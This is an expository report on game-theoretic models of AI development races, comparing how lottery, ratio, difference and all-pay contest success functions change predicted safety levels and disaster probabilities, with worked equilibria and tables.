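# How AI race safety predictions depend on the assumed contest success function

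## What a contest success function is and where it enters an AI race model

In an AI race, several developers compete to build a powerful AI system first, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They use models to estimate how much safety the developers give up in order to win, and how likely a disaster becomes. These models need a formula that turns the developers' efforts into their chances of winning, which economists call a contest success function, or CSF. Changing the CSF can change a model's prediction about safety, and in some cases reverse it.

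At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather slow down do not.

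### The standard race model

Most formal work on the question builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has some capability x and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its performance is k = x − s. The team with the highest performance wins and builds its system. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that destroys every team's payoff.

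A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep nearly all of this but drop the rule that the highest performance always wins. Research involves luck, they argue, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their two-player version each side has a probability of winning, p₁ or p₂, and the first side's expected payoff is

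u₁ = p₁s₁ + (1 − e)p₂s₂.

Cutting s₁ affects this payoff in two ways. It makes disaster more likely if the developer wins, and it raises k₁, which increases the developer's chance of winning. The CSF governs only the second effect, by determining how much a small gain in performance raises that chance.

The developers' choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams with e = 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's when it chooses s. The team with the higher performance wins. If both choose total safety (s = 1), each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team drops to s = 0.9 while the other stays at total safety, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, so total safety is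 not an equilibrium.

If both teams choose s = 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that cuts its safety to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.5 wins more often, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238 because more of its wins end in disaster. If it instead raises its safety to 0.6, its expected payoff falls to 0.243. Larger changes in either direction don't help either, so s = 0.5 is the equilibrium, as Armstrong and colleagues derive for these values. At this equilibrium, the probability of disaster is one half, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose total safety.

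Later models keep the trade-off but change the components. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers divide a budget between safety, which determines the probability of disaster, and performance, which determines how competitive they are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

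### The four formulas

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) defines a contest success function (CSF) as a function that translates all participants' efforts into their probabilities of winning and losing. A contestant's probability of winning rises with its own effort and falls with everyone else's. Economists have used CSFs to model advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, sport, patent races and war. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2022) compares the CSF's role in the theory of contests to the production function's role in the theory of the firm. A production function relates a firm's inputs to its output.

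AI race models use four forms. For two developers they are:

| Form | Developer 1's chance of winning | Odds of 1 against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | k₁ / (k₁ + k₂) | k₁ / k₂ |
| Ratio | k₁^r / (k₁^r + k₂^r) | (k₁ / k₂)^r |
| Difference | exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)) | exp(m(k₁ − k₂)) |
| All-pay | 1 if k₁ > k₂, ½ if they tie, 0 if k₁ < k₂ | certainty for the leader |

The numbers r and m measure decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When either is 0, performance has no influence and both developers are equally likely to win. As either grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, so the all-pay form is the extreme case of both the ratio and the difference form. The lottery form is the ratio form with r = 1. With more than two developers, the first three forms still divide each developer's term by the sum of all developers' terms.

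The ratio form became famous through the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning privileges such as a monopoly rather than on producing anything. Jia and colleagues trace an earlier use to a 1958 paper on advertising. The name "lottery" fits the case r = 1 because effort then works like buying raffle tickets. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains Tullock's arithmetic with an example in which Alan and Bob buy A and B tickets, and Alan's chance of winning is his share of all the tickets.

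The difference form comes from Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). Under Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits any amount. Hirshleifer objected that countries sometimes surrender without a fight and keep something. His logistic curve leaves the weaker side a chance. With m = 0.04, one of the values he plots, a side that commits 0 against 100 has about a 2% chance of winning.

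His other complaint concerned where extra effort raises the chance of winning most. He argued that in battle the great gain comes from moving just past the enemy's strength, and the difference form is steepest at an exact tie. The ratio form with r = 3 is steepest when a side has about 79% of its rival's strength. With r of 1 or less, each additional unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. This matters for an AI race because the steepest point is where a small cut in safety most increases a developer's chance of winning.

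The all-pay form takes its name from the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder gets the prize and every bidder pays its bid. Hirshleifer cites a study of such contests by Arye Hillman and John Riley from the late 1980s, and notes that Frederick Lanchester's older theory of combat also made victory certain for the larger force. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a recent experiment, uses this rule in a game about AI companies. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the company furthest ahead when the race stops takes the final prize. After nine rounds, a company that made one unsafe move leads an always-safe rival by half a step, while a company that made nine leads by 4.5 steps. Either lead wins the prize if the company survives a separate draw, in which each unsafe move raises the risk of losing everything it has earned.

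Jia and colleagues call Hirshleifer's logistic formula the "logit" and reserve "difference form" for another family, in which the winning probability is a constant plus one side's score minus the other's. Models of AI races mostly use the logistic version, and "difference form" means that version here.

### What the same lead is worth

Suppose a developer with performance 3 competes against a rival with performance 2. Under the lottery form, the developer's chance of winning is 3/5, or 60%. Under the ratio form with r = 3, it is 3³/(3³ + 2³) = 27/35, or about 77%. Under the difference form with m = 1, the performance gap of 1 gives odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. Under the all-pay form, the developer is certain to win.

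These differences could be a matter of decisiveness alone. Raise m from 1 to about 1.22 and the difference form also gives 77%, so a single pair of performances cannot tell it from the ratio form. The two separate once the performances change:

| Performance | Lottery | Ratio (r = 3) | Difference (m = 1) | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 60% | 77% | 73% | 100% |
| 6 against 4 | 60% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
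| 103 against 102 | 50.2% | 50.7% | 73% | 100% |

Doubling both performances doesn't change the win probabilities under the lottery and ratio forms, which depend only on proportions, but it raises the leader's probability under the difference form because the gap grows from 1 to 2. Adding 100 to both changes the lottery and ratio results but leaves the difference form at 73%. The lead of 1 falls from half of the rival's performance in the first row to under 1% of it in the last, so the ratio form gives the leader almost no advantage.

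Suppose AI developers' performance grows many times over during a race while the absolute gap between the top two stays the same. Under the ratio form, their chances of winning become nearly equal, while under the difference form the leader's odds against the runner-up don't change. If the proportional gap stays the same instead, those odds stay fixed under the ratio form and keep shifting in the leader's favor under the difference form.

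### A choice of form is partly a choice of units

The two forms in the table are closely related, because replacing performance k with its natural logarithm, ln k, turns the difference form into the ratio form. Each term becomes exp(m ln k), which equals k^m, so r = m. With the earlier figures, the gap between ln 3 and ln 2 is 0.405, and with m = 3 the odds are exp(1.216) = 3.375, the same as 27 to 8.

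So two modellers can use different forms and make identical predictions. This can happen if one applies the ratio form to raw computing power and the other applies the difference form to its base-10 logarithm, so that ten times the computing power is a lead of 1. With m = 1 in the difference form, a tenfold lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and the ratio form gives the same predictions with r at about 0.43. The modellers disagree only if they differ on whether equal proportional leads or equal absolute leads are worth the same on a given scale.

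Units also determine what a value of m means. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the difference form to the dates, measured in months, when AI labs reach a very advanced system. He sets the decisiveness m at 0.075 per month, or 0.9 per year, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The exponent r has no unit, so it needs no conversion.

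Another reason to use the difference form for dates is that the gap between two dates doesn't depend on where the calendar starts, while their ratio does. In Gan's example, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins with probability 55%, and that probability would be the same if all three labs arrived a month earlier.

In the standard race, it matters whether k is raw performance or its logarithm, because safety is subtracted from k. If k is raw performance, total safety lowers it by one unit, which is a third of the performance of a developer with capability 3 but less than 1% for one with capability 103. If k is a logarithm, subtracting s multiplies raw performance by exp(−s), so total safety reduces every developer's raw performance by the same 63%. A modeller who replaces the ratio form with the difference form but keeps k = x − s therefore changes the race itself, since the same sacrifice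 of safety now improves the odds by a different amount. The subtraction can also make k negative, for instance when a developer with capability 0.4 chooses total safety, and the difference form allows this but the ratio form does not.

### A probability of winning or a share of the prize

Hirshleifer observed that p can be either the chance of winning the whole prize or the share of it that a contestant receives. Work on AI uses both readings. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat p as a probability, arguing that a sudden technological lead could shift power too abruptly for states to bargain over shares. Gan also treats p as a probability, but of winning a commercial prize, which need not go to whoever arrives first. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, p is the share each of two firms gets of a continuing stream of profit. The shares follow the difference form, and the total to be divided grows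 with a firm's own technology.

For a risk-neutral developer, one that values a gamble at its average payoff, the two readings are often interchangeable. A 60% chance of $100 billion and a guaranteed 60% share of $100 billion are both worth $60 billion to it. A cautious developer would prefer the guaranteed share. If it values money at the square root of the amount in billions, for example, the share is worth about 7.7 and the gamble 6. The two readings also differ if dividing the market shrinks the total, as it might when rivals who share customers cut their prices.

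If the race could end in disaster, a further condition is that the risk of disaster must not depend on who wins. Suppose developer 1 has a 60% chance of winning and a safety level of 0.5, its rival has a safety level of 0.9, and e = 1. If only the winner deploys its system, developer 1's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the two instead divide the market 60 to 40 and both deploy, with the chance of avoiding disaster equal to the average of their safety levels, 0.7, developer 1's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It is higher in the second case because the rival's higher safety level reduces the risk to developer 1's profits.

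Emery-Xu and colleagues model the range between these cases by giving the winner's safety a weight w, from one half to 1, and the loser's safety a weight of 1 − w. At w = 1, only the winner's safety matters, as in the standard model. At w = 1/2, the risk is the same whoever wins, so a risk-neutral developer has no reason to distinguish a probability of winning from a share of the prize. The risk is also the same whoever wins in Gan's model, because a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake.

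The loser's weight changes behaviour as well as payoffs. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when neither side knows its capability, equilibrium safety falls as this weight rises. Each developer still bears the whole performance loss from its own caution, while more of the benefit goes to its rival.

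## The same race solved under each form

Published AI race models usually differ in several assumptions at once. Jensen and colleagues use the lottery form and let developers choose any split between safety and performance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference form, studies two states rather than companies, and lets each state choose only between racing and pausing. If two such models make different predictions about safety, the CSF is only one possible reason.

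The calculations below solve the same race several times, changing only the CSF to isolate its effect. They are original to this report. The race keeps the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues and the rule k = x − s, and only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. Unlike in the earlier example, every developer knows everyone's capability.

### The slope at a tie

Suppose two developers have the same capability and both choose safety s, so each wins half the time. Developer 1 considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

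The cut makes each of developer 1's wins less likely to end well. Because developer 1 wins half the time, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The cut also raises its performance by ε, which increases its chance of winning by ε times the slope of the CSF (the extra chance of winning per unit of performance). Each extra win is worth s to developer 1 and replaces a rival's win worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is ε × slope × es.

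At an equilibrium the cost and the gain are equal, which gives

s = 1 / (2e × slope at a tie).

If this formula gives more than 1, both developers choose total safety. So for two equal developers, all that matters about the CSF is how steep it is when they are level.

The difference form has a slope of m/4 at a tie, so s = 2/(em). The ratio form has a slope of r/(4k), which depends on performance k and therefore on safety s. Substituting k = x − s and solving gives s = 2x/(er + 2). The all-pay form has an infinite slope at a tie. If both developers took any precautions, either could reduce them slightly and turn an even chance into a certain win, so they undercut each other until s = 0.

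With e = 1 and x = 1, the results are:

| Form | Slope at the tie | Safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ratio (r = 2) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference (m = 4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference (m = 8) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All-pay | infinite | 0 | 1 |

In the lottery, if both developers choose s = 2/3, each has performance 1/3 and an expected payoff of 0.333. If one lowers s to 0.5 while the other stays at 2/3, it wins 60% of the time, but its payoff falls to 0.30. Raising s to 0.8 also reduces its payoff to 0.30, because it then wins only 37.5% of the time.

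The same rule explains why the all-pay race in the previous section ended at s = 0.5 and not at zero. The teams in that race did not know their capabilities, and this uncertainty smoothed out the sudden jump in the all-pay form. A cut of 0.01 in safety therefore raised a team's chance of winning by only about one percentage point, which is a slope of 1, as in the r = 2 and m = 4 rows above.

Because only the slope matters, setting m to r divided by equilibrium performance makes the difference form match the ratio form's prediction for two equal developers. Observing how careful two equal developers are therefore wouldn't show which form applies, but observing how they respond when some other feature of the race changes can. With r = 2 and m = 4, the two forms predict the same safety when e is 1, but if e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.67 under the ratio form and to 1 under the difference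 form. The rise is smaller under the ratio form because extra caution lowers both developers' performance, which makes the CSF steeper and restores part of the temptation to cut corners.

The choice of form also determines whether total safety can be an equilibrium. Under the difference form, total safety is an equilibrium whenever em is 2 or less. Under the ratio form with x = 1, it is never an equilibrium, however small r is, because two developers that both choose total safety have zero performance, and either can then win the race for certain by cutting safety slightly.

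Hirshleifer found the same contrast in contests where the sides choose how much to spend on fighting. Under the ratio form, at least one of two rivals always spends something, because if neither did, the smallest commitment would raise a side's success from 50% to 100%. Under his logistic form, peace can last. In his example, the prize is worth 100 and m is 0.04, so the slope at a tie is 0.01. One unit of effort then costs 1 and brings an expected gain of 1, so neither side has a reason to start spending.

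The outcome also depends on which safety levels developers can choose. Roussel and colleagues give each state two options, a pause with s = 1 and a race with s = 0.85, representing a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the developers in the common race had only these two options, with e = 1, a mutual pause would be stable up to m = 2.38 instead of m = 2, because they could no longer make the small safety cuts that first undermine total safety. A mutual race would be stable from about m = 2.02 upward. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

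Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" and attribute it to the binary choice combined with a catastrophe that can be worse than losing to the rival. In the common race with e = 1, a catastrophe is no worse than losing, so the binary choice is enough to produce Trust.

### What growth in capability does

When r = 6 and m = 8, both forms give a safety level of 0.25 at x = 1. We then double both developers' capabilities, and double them again.

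Under the ratio form, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1 as capability grows, because the same sacrifice of performance has less effect on the odds. Under the difference form, the effect of that sacrifice doesn't change, so safety stays at 0.25.

These results depend on subtracting s from capability, which means a given level of safety reduces performance by the same amount at any capability. If safety instead reduces performance by a fixed fraction, then k = x(1 − s). Cutting safety by ε now adds εx to performance, and the condition for two equal developers becomes s = 1/(2ex × slope). The ratio form then gives s = 2/(er + 2), which no longer depends on x. The difference form gives s = 2/(emx), which falls as capability grows.

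| Capability of each developer | Ratio (r = 6), fixed amount | Difference (m = 8), fixed amount | Ratio (r = 6), fixed fraction | Difference (m = 8), fixed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

Technical progress shared equally by both developers can make the race safer, leave it as it was, or make it more dangerous. The effect depends on assumptions about whether the CSF compares proportions or gaps and how the cost of safety grows with capability.

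A fixed fraction seems the more natural assumption when safety and performance draw on the same computing power. A developer that devotes a tenth of its chips to safety gives up the same fraction whether it owns a thousand or a million. Jensen and colleagues model the division this way, but also allow a given level of safety to become harder to reach as performance rises. In that case the sacrifice safety requires could grow faster than capability, and the reassuring first column of the table would be the least realistic of the four.

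The last column treats a lead of one unit as worth the same even when both developers are four times as capable. This is a strong assumption if performance is measured in computing power. If performance is measured as the logarithm of computing power instead, the difference form becomes the ratio form, and growth has no effect on safety in the fixed-fraction case. Predicting that progress by itself erodes safety therefore requires a reason to think that absolute gaps decide the race.

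### When one developer is ahead

Unequal developers are not tied, so the slope at a tie no longer determines the equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, for every positive m, the difference-form race with known capabilities has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. This equilibrium generally has no simple formula, but it nearly has one when e = 1.

Under the difference form, one more unit of performance raises a developer's chance of winning by m times its own chance times its rival's chance. Setting the cost of a small cut in safety equal to the gain then gives

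s₁ = 1/(m × p₂) and s₂ = 1/(m × p₁).

Each developer's safety falls as its rival's chance of winning rises. The leading developer's rival will probably lose, so the leader has less to gain from reducing safety.

Take m = 4 and a capability gap of about 0.31. The leader chooses s = 0.625 and the follower 0.417. The leader gives up two thirds of its lead for safety, so its performance is ahead by only 0.10 and it wins 60% of the time. The probability of disaster is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.583 = 0.46, compared with 0.50 when there is no gap, so the lead reduces the risk only slightly.

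Under the all-pay form, the same lead matters far more. The leader picks a safety level of 0.31, equal to the gap. If it picked anything higher, the follower could overtake it while still keeping some precautions, and would prefer that to losing. The leader wins, and the probability of disaster is 0.69, compared with certain disaster when neither had a lead.

The next table gives the probability of disaster for four gaps. The follower's capability is always 1, which matters only for the ratio form.

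| Capability gap | Ratio (r = 2) | Difference (m = 4) | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0 |

The all-pay and difference forms give the same risk at a gap of about 0.69, and the all-pay form gives less risk at larger gaps. Under the all-pay form, a leader with a lead of at least 1 can choose total safety and still be certain to win. Under the difference form, luck eases the pressure on evenly matched developers but also lets a less safe follower sometimes win. At a gap of 1, the leader again chooses total safety, but the follower wins 22% of the time with a safety level of only 0.32.

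For the same reason, greater decisiveness does not always increase the danger. With the gap held at 0.31, raising m from 4 to about 25 increases the probability of disaster from 0.46 to 0.75. Raising it further lowers the probability toward the all-pay value of 0.69. At m = 25 the follower has almost abandoned safety and still wins about one race in seven. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern in simulations with randomly drawn, publicly known capabilities, where risk rises steeply with m and then falls slightly once m is above 20.

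In the ratio column, the fall in the probability of disaster from 0.50 to 0.40 comes mostly from added capability. Moving from two developers with capability 1 each to a pair with 1.31 and 1 creates a gap, but it also raises total capability, which increases safety by itself under the ratio form. Two equal developers with the same total would have capability 1.155 each and a 0.42 probability of disaster, so the gap accounts for only 0.02 of the fall.

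### More developers

Now return to equal developers and let there be N of them. Each wins with probability 1/N, so a small cut in safety costs a developer ε/N instead of ε/2. The gain is still ε × slope × es, and the condition becomes s = 1/(N × e × slope). With N developers level, the slope is m(N − 1)/N² under the difference form and r(N − 1)/(kN²) under the ratio form. The solutions are

s = N / (em(N − 1)) for the difference form, and

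s = N / (N + er(N − 1)) for the ratio form with x = 1.

Safety falls in both cases as N grows. With e = 1, safety for two, three and five developers is 0.50, 0.375 and 0.31 when m = 4, and 0.50, 0.43 and 0.38 when r = 2. The first few added developers cause most of the drop, because safety does not fall below 0.25 when m = 4 or 0.33 when r = 2, however many enter. Under the all-pay form, two equal developers already give up all safety, so adding a third cannot lower it further.

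When a rival joins, a small gain in performance becomes less likely to decide the race, which should make every developer more careful. But each developer also becomes less likely to win, which weakens its reason to be careful, because this race assumes that a developer's own recklessness can hurt it only if it wins. The second effect is always larger here, and the assumption behind it is unrelated to the CSF.

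### Who can cause the disaster

So far only the winner's system could cause a disaster. In practice a losing developer may also have trained or released something dangerous. Four assumptions about the source of the disaster are possible within the same race:

- Only the winner's safety counts, as before.
- The chance of avoiding disaster is the average of all the developers' safety levels.
- Every developer carries its own independent risk, and a disaster at any of them ruins all, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the safety levels.
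- The least careful developer alone sets the risk.

The table shows the solution to the race under each assumption, using the lottery form with x = 1 and e = 1/4, so a rival's safe success is worth three quarters as much as winning. Each cell gives the safety level and then the probability of disaster.

| Source of the disaster | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.889, 11.1% | 0.857, 14.3% | 0.833, 16.7% |
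| Average of all | 0.875, 12.5% | 0.833, 16.7% | 0.800, 20.0% |
| Independent risk from each | 0.933, 12.9% | 0.938, 17.6% | 0.952, 21.6% |
| Least careful developer | 0.933, 6.7% | 0.938, 6.3% | 0.952, 4.8% |

With the CSF unchanged, adding developers makes each one less careful in the top two rows and more careful in the bottom two. When any developer can cause the disaster, one that cuts its safety risks whatever it would have received, including the value of losing safely. With e = 1/4, the amount at risk falls only from an average of 0.875 with two developers to 0.80 with five. The gain from a little extra performance falls much faster because there are more rivals to beat, so each developer is more careful.

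The reversal depends on e. If e = 1, losing safely is worth nothing, so a developer's only stake is its chance of winning, and more developers mean less safety under all four assumptions. In the bottom two rows, a third developer raises safety only if e is below 1/2. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds the same reversal using the ratio form, with the least careful developer setting the risk, if developers value winning no more than they fear the catastrophe. That condition is the same limit on e, expressed in different units.

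The equilibrium in the last row is also the best of many. Any lower common level of safety would be stable too, since a developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. A group of developers could settle on taking no precautions, and none of them could improve the outcome alone.

In the third row, every developer becomes more careful as others enter, yet the total risk rises from 12.9% to 21.6% because a disaster can start in more places. Gan finds a similar result in one version of his model of AI labs. In his main version, each of N labs carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, and additional labs make every lab race harder. When he fixes the hazard per lab instead, the contest's pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and then declines, so labs can slow down as others enter. Total risk still rose in every case he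 calculated, from one lab to five. Both versions use the same difference-form CSF.

When the loser's safety also counts, the effect depends on how the risks combine. With two developers, averaging the risks lowers safety from 0.889 to 0.875, in line with the result of Emery-Xu and colleagues, while treating them as independent raises it to 0.933. Under averaging, each unit of a developer's caution removes half as much risk as it would if the developer were alone, whereas under independent risks its caution removes all of the danger it creates.

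Jensen and colleagues solve their lottery-form race both with independent risks and with risk from the winner alone. Their first two results, about how the price of computing power affects safety, hold in both cases, but their later results depend on which risk assumption they use.

The result also depends on whether newcomers add resources. In the race above, each additional developer brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. They find that each firm then devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety (summarized in UChicago Harris 2026), and that the risk of catastrophe rises. Polborn also co-wrote the paper with the opposite result, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions and not from rival schools of thought.

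In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the more advanced firm creates risk, so a firm that is behind can accelerate without adding risk until it catches up.

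## All-pay races, in which the front-runner wins for certain

Armstrong and colleagues circulated their all-pay race in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

Each team draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Total safety always lowers performance by one unit, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of total safety. If μ is 10, reducing safety rarely changes the order. Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

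### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s₁ and wins, the laggard receives (1 − e)s₁. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety just below s₁ − Δ. It then wins for certain, and its payoff is just below s₁ − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s₁ − Δ > (1 − e)s₁, or s₁ > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. When Δ/e is below 1, the laggard chooses Δ/e − Δ, which equals (1 − e)Δ/e. The two teams then have equal performance, and we assume that the leader wins a tie. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose.

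With Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard chooses 0.3. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing and could get no more by winning. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4 and get more than the 0.35 it would get by losing. The probability of disaster is 0.4, even though the leader is certain to win.

Other pairs of choices are also stable. The laggard could take no precautions, and the leader would then have to choose 0.3. But if the leader made a mistake, the laggard would win a race it would rather have lost, so the safer pair is more plausible.

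### Enmity, numbers and information

When teams know nobody's capability, each chooses s = μ/(eN), where N is the number of teams. When each knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(eN − e + 1). Both formulas stop at 1. Averaging over the random capabilities gives the probability of disaster, shown here for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
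|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every column, and going from two teams to five increases it. When capabilities are public, the risk rises with more teams because the average gap between the top two, μ/(N + 1), shrinks from μ/3 to μ/6, which leaves the leader less room for caution.

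Raising μ makes the race safer. With two teams and e = 1, doubling μ to 2 lowers the three risks to 0, 0.33 and 0.42. As μ approaches zero, the teams abandon safety regardless of what they know.

Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on what teams know about each other's capabilities. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 9.7% to 21.9%.

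Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. In the second row of the table, it lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42.

### The cliff

Two equal teams keep undercutting each other's precautions until neither has any left, because the smallest cut turns an even chance of winning into certainty. Once a trailing team is close enough to the leader, an arbitrarily small cut can likewise turn its certain defeat into certain victory.

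*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, argues that this discontinuity in the payoffs causes the race to the bottom. In its first model, two players with equal resources each divide them between safety and capabilities, and whoever spends more on capabilities wins. Slightly outspending the rival brings a finite gain for an infinitesimal increase in risk. The post calls this model unrealistic because the slower player sometimes gets lucky, and because no one can move a billionth of a researcher's effort from safety to capabilities.

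Coarser choices alone would not help much. If safety can change only in steps of 0.1, two equal teams with e = 1 still undercut each other until s = 0.2. At that point, another step down would double a team's chance of winning but halve its safety, so the team would gain nothing.

Luck makes more difference. The post's second model gives each player a chance of winning that changes smoothly with its spending. Translated into the terms used here, a small cut in safety pays only if

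(% fall in own safety) / (% rise in own chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)s₂/s₁.

With e = 0.5 and equal safety levels, the right-hand side is 0.5. A 1% cut in safety is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2%, for example from 50% to above 51%. If the rival is twice as safe, the right-hand side is zero and the player should not cut safety at all. In an all-pay race between equals, any cut, however small, doubles the chance of winning, from 50% to 100%.

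A commenter who had summarized the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* applied the criticism to the information result. Not knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer because a developer's chance of winning then changes gradually, instead of jumping from zero to one when it pulls ahead. If luck already makes that change gradual, telling developers more about each other may do little harm. The commenter thought real races were like this, since nobody knows who will win and a company that reaches the market second can still earn a lot.

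The assumption that the front-runner wins for certain can still be defended as the limiting case of the smoother forms. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that many contests with uncertainty approach this case as the uncertainty vanishes. Roussel and colleagues' model is an example, because its decisiveness m is 1 divided by the level of technological uncertainty.

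The predictions converge too. At m = 100, two equal developers with e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.02, close to the all-pay prediction of 0. But luck then plays almost no part in who wins. A performance lead of 0.05, one twentieth of what a developer gives up for total safety, wins 99.3% of the time. The all-pay form is a good approximation only if the effect of luck is far smaller than the performance developers can gain by cutting corners.

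### Bids that everyone pays

In the all-pay auction, unlike in this race, the loser also pays its bid. Suppose two bidders compete for a prize worth 100 to each. No fixed pair of bids is stable. If one bids 40, the other will bid 41, and the first would then rather have bid 42 or nothing.

Baye and colleagues show that the bidders must randomize their bids. In this example, each picks any bid between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood. A bid of 40 then wins 40% of the time, so it brings in 40 on average, which equals its cost. Every other bid in the range also breaks even on average. On average, each bidder spends 50 and the two together spend the full value of the prize, so neither expects a profit.

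Spending falls when the bidders are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one bidder and 80 to the other, a gap that can also represent a difference in ability. The weaker bidder now stays out 20% of the time. Average total spending is 72, the stronger bidder expects a profit of 20, and the weaker one still expects nothing.

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a losing team is not harmed by having given up its safety too. In this respect the race resembles an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. In an all-pay auction, a bidder who expects to lose wants to take its bid back, so no fixed pair of bids is stable. But a team that expects to lose the AI race has no reason to restore its precautions. It is no worse off staying just behind the leader, so the teams settle on definite safety levels and do not randomize.

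The expected payoffs in the race and the auction are nevertheless similar. With e = 1, two equal teams each have an expected payoff of zero, as two equal bidders do. If one team leads by Δ, its expected payoff is Δ (up to a maximum of 1) and its rival's is zero, much as the stronger bidder keeps the difference between the two valuations. However, the teams use up the prize by making disaster more likely rather than by spending money, as bidders do.

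Real developers cut corners on safety and also spend money on chips and salaries. That spending is an all-pay bid, because a developer that loses the race doesn't get the money back. A model that includes only corner-cutting therefore leaves out one reason a trailing developer might drop out, and its exit would relieve the pressure on the leader.

### Races that pay along the way

AI companies earn money before anyone reaches a final goal. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) add these earnings to a race of W development steps. Safe developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, v. Each round, the developers divide the market in proportion to their speeds, which is the lottery form, but the first to finish takes the whole final prize.

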